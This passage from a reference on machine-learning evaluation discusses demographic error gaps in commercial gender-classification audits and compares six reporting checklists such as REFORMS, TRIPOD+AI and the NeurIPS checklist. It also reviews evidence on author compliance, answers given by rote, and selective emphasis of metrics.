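Microsoft's 6.3% overall error is an average of four very different error rates, weighted by each group's share of the test set. With the same four rates and Adience's mix of faces, the overall error would be 2.7%. The mix of groups affects overall error in the same way that the mix of classes affects accuracy.

Face++ had a similar gap in the first audit, misclassifying 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. By the second audit, its error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 4.1%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

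The comparison is some of the better evidence that publishing results by group changes what developers do. All three companies in the first audit improved most on the group with the most errors, while two companies it hadn't named still had gaps similar in size to those the first audit found. But this was not an experiment, because nobody assigned companies at random. The second audit also reused the first audit's photographs, so the companies may have improved more on those portraits than on faces in general.

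In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported tests of 189 algorithms for face recognition, a related technology that judges whether two photographs show the same person. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that infers gender from faces.

Results for individual groups are less precise because each group has fewer people. The new benchmark had about 271 darker-skinned women, so the 95% interval around Microsoft's 20.8% error rate runs from about 16% to 26%, which is narrow enough to show a gap of 20 points. In the screening example, a group that makes up a tenth of the test set would have about ten ill people, and a recall of 60% would have an interval from about 31% to 83%. Authors should still report the counts for such a group so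 that other researchers can pool them, but they shouldn't draw conclusions from the percentage.

### What six sets of rules require

Researchers have written many reporting rules, and the ones below are for different kinds of paper.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items, agreed on by 19 researchers, for research in any field that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 main items and covers models that estimate a patient's risk or diagnosis. STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a disease. It extends STARD 2015, a checklist for diagnostic tests of all kinds.

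*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is a guide to choosing measures for image analysis. Researchers describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", which includes class imbalance and the size of the objects in the image, and then follow a decision tree to suitable measures. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2019) proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with a finished model. Authors must attach the NeurIPS checklist to every paper they submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

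| Rules | Class balance | Baselines | Selection of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Number of cases in each class, overall and in each split | Reasons why the baselines are well tuned and the comparison fair | Target population, source of the sample, why it is representative, exclusions with reasons |
| TRIPOD+AI | Number of people with and without the outcome in each analysis, and any correction for imbalance | References to existing models, but no required comparison | Eligibility criteria, representativeness, differences between training and test data |
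| STARD-AI (items from STARD 2015) | Full table of test results against true diagnoses | None | Whether patients came consecutively, at random or by convenience, and how severe their disease was |
| Metrics Reloaded | Part of the problem fingerprint | Guessing at the class rates, in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* | Mostly outside its scope |
| Model cards | No fixed item, but results for each relevant group | None | Description of the test data and the reasons for choosing them, with the intended use |
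| NeurIPS checklist | No separate item | No separate item | Details of data splits, and claims that match how far the results generalize |

Several reporting items address distortions described earlier in this reference. The *REFORMS checklist template* by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues warns in its guidance on measures that accuracy may be unsuitable under heavy imbalance, and its guidance on leakage cites the preterm birth studies that oversampled before splitting the data. The STARD item on severity would expose a study that compared very ill patients with healthy volunteers. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to explain how they chose any threshold and, if they resampled the data, to report whether they corrected the model's probabilities afterwards. This matters because a model trained on data in which positives are artificially common overestimates everyone's risk.

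The reporting rules are weakest on the no-skill score. REFORMS, TRIPOD+AI and the NeurIPS checklist have no separate item for it, so a paper could satisfy all three and still report 99.1% accuracy without mentioning that the no-skill score is 99.0%. Readers could work out the no-skill score from the class counts that REFORMS and TRIPOD+AI require.

The rules also require the least of the papers where much of the trouble arises. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on machine learning methods, "such as a typical NeurIPS paper", from the scope of REFORMS because its claims are about performance on a benchmark, not about a population. They add that parts of the checklist may still be useful there. But papers on malware detection or fault prediction often propose a method, test it on a benchmark, and let readers infer that it would work on real apps or code, which is a claim about a population.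 If researchers treat such a paper as a methods paper, the only form they must complete may have no item on class balance.

### Do authors follow the rules?

In the largest study of checklist answers, *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklists that authors had completed for four language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Three of the conferences required authors to answer every item, but they could answer "no".

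Reporting seems to have improved when the checklist arrived. An earlier team that included Smith and Dodge read 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and recorded which of ten details each contained. Accepted papers from 2020 and 2021 reported eight of the ten more often. But the comparison is biased in the checklist's favor, because the later figures are the authors' own answers, while the earlier ones come from a team that read the papers. After that first rise, answers varied by only about two points on average from one conference to the next, so there was no further progress.

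On the items closest to this subject, authors usually answered "yes" for data statistics, data splits and the explanation of excluded data, but fewer than half did for summary statistics such as a mean, a variance or error bars. Two of the conferences mentioned label distributions in their item on data statistics, but only as an example of what authors might report, so a "yes" doesn't show that a paper gave its class counts.

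Checklist answers were not always true. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed the claim for only 27.7%. Magnusson and colleagues calculate that if authors in language processing overstated to the same degree, the true share there would be about 33%, not 45.9%. Some authors may have answered "yes" because they planned to release the code later. In their final versions, 74.4% of accepted NeurIPS papers linked to code, though accepted papers are not a fair sample of all submissions, and the checklist was only one of several measures the conference introduced that year.

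Reviewers found the answers moderately useful. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of NeurIPS reviewers called them useful for evaluating the submission. At two of the language conferences, 77% of reviewers found them somewhat or very useful, but reviewers had no option to say they hadn't read the answers.

In medicine, journals and researchers have had longer to adopt the rules. The first version of TRIPOD came out in 2015. In 2024, Collins and colleagues cited many reviews that found studies of prediction models still left out key details. A review of cancer studies is titled *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods in oncology needs to be improved*. These reviews show that publishing a rule doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. They can't show that TRIPOD had no effect, because nobody knows how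 the same papers would have looked without it, and many of the authors may never have opened the checklist.

Other evidence is more favourable. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which checklists improved reporting in other sciences. In *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) note that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know them well. Awareness and enforcement of the guidelines seem to matter more than their wording.

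### Answers by rote

The most common objection to checklists is that authors tick the boxes without thinking. In the data from Magnusson and colleagues, 848 authors or teams (8.2%) gave the same answer to every item. Of these, 664 answered "yes" throughout, which is suspicious because few papers can include everything on the list. Reviewers accepted the all-"yes" submissions less often than average, by 3 to 10 points depending on the conference, even though acceptance otherwise rose with the number of "yes" answers. The 8.2% is only a rough estimate of how many answered without thinking, because some of those papers may have included everything on the list, and the figure misses authors who answered carelessly but varied their answers.

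Conferences have limited ability to enforce reporting rules. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, according to the instructions included in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a paper submitted in the conference's format. But NeurIPS (2026) also reminds reviewers that answering "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. This policy is reasonable because punishing a "no" would encourage authors to answer "yes" falsely, but it also lets authors leave out error bars with little risk if they say so.

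*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes the conference's 2024 trial of a language model as a checking assistant. The assistant compared each checklist answer with the text of the paper and listed discrepancies. It could catch an author who claimed to report error bars and didn't, but it couldn't detect 30 patients whom the paper never mentioned.

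Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, makes a more basic objection in *Standard error of what now* (2025), which is that nobody has shown that the NeurIPS checklist improves papers. He points out that it has grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, with three times as many items, and he calls much of it "ridiculous infantilizing boilerplate". His complaint about evidence is fair, and it applies beyond NeurIPS. TRIPOD+AI includes the items that at least 70% of a panel of experts called desirable or essential. That is a sensible way to collect expert opinion, but it doesn't test whether the items prevent errors.

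Recht is less convincing about error bars. For a mathematics test with 15 questions, Recht would rather look at the answers than calculate a standard error. Reading the answers is enough when the claim is that a machine can solve a hard problem at all, since one solution proves it. But a recall of 60% is a rate, and its confidence interval is 19 points wide even with 100 positives. Recht also considers it pointless for the conference to require authors to state what their error bars capture. But a reader can't tell unless the paper says so, and in the medical imaging papers that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, the standard deviations seldom measured the noise in the test set.

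In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht would keep only one mandate, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. The civil war studies provide good support for this, since open code and data allowed Kapoor and Narayanan to find the leakage. A reader with the predictions can also calculate any measure for any group. But published code starts from the published dataset, so it can't show which cases the researchers dropped earlier or which population they had in mind. Authors still have to report both.

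### Long tables and selective emphasis

More measures also give authors more to choose from. Suppose a second screening classifier finds 80 of the 100 ill people and raises 200 false alarms.

| | First classifier | Rival | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 97.8% | First |
| Precision | 54.5% | 28.6% | First |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.42 | First |
| MCC | 0.57 | 0.47 | First |
| Recall | 60% | 80% | Rival |
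| Balanced accuracy | 79.7% | 89.0% | Rival |

The developers of either classifier could print the whole table, put their own best row in the abstract and claim an improvement without breaking any rule about completeness. Medical researchers call this overinterpretation "spin", and Collins and colleagues list it among the known faults of prediction studies. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, by the checklist's developers, describes another form, in which authors declare a model fit for clinical use without evidence that it works outside the test conditions.

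The obvious remedy is to choose the main measure before seeing any results, but the reporting rules stop short of requiring this. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to give reasons for their measures and to state where readers can find the study's protocol, or say that they did not prepare one. A separate checklist for abstracts requires the number of participants, the number who had the outcome, and performance with confidence intervals. An abstract that followed it could not report 99.1% accuracy without also reporting that 100 participants were ill.

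Reporting the four counts is also a good defence. With them, a reader can see that the rival finds 20 more ill people but raises 150 more false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra patient, and can decide whether that is worthwhile. The counts fit on one line, while a table of six measures takes six lines and leaves the trade-off implicit. A longer table is worth having only when it adds results the reader can't calculate from the counts, such as those for other thresholds or different groups of people.

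Counts are also harder to supply by rote than a "yes", because an author has to look them up. A reviewer can then test them against the other scores with the arithmetic that exposed the retinal vessel papers. Reporting the count of positives did not prevent the error in one preterm birth study, but it helped Fazekas and Kovács trace the study's scores to synthetic patients.

Checklists work less well against faults that leave no such trace. The REFORMS developers give the example of a widely reported study that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. The developers found that the model's test data overlapped with, or closely resembled, its training data. Honest answers to the checklist's items on leakage would have exposed this only if the researchers had known about the mistake. The developers call a checklist "far from enough".
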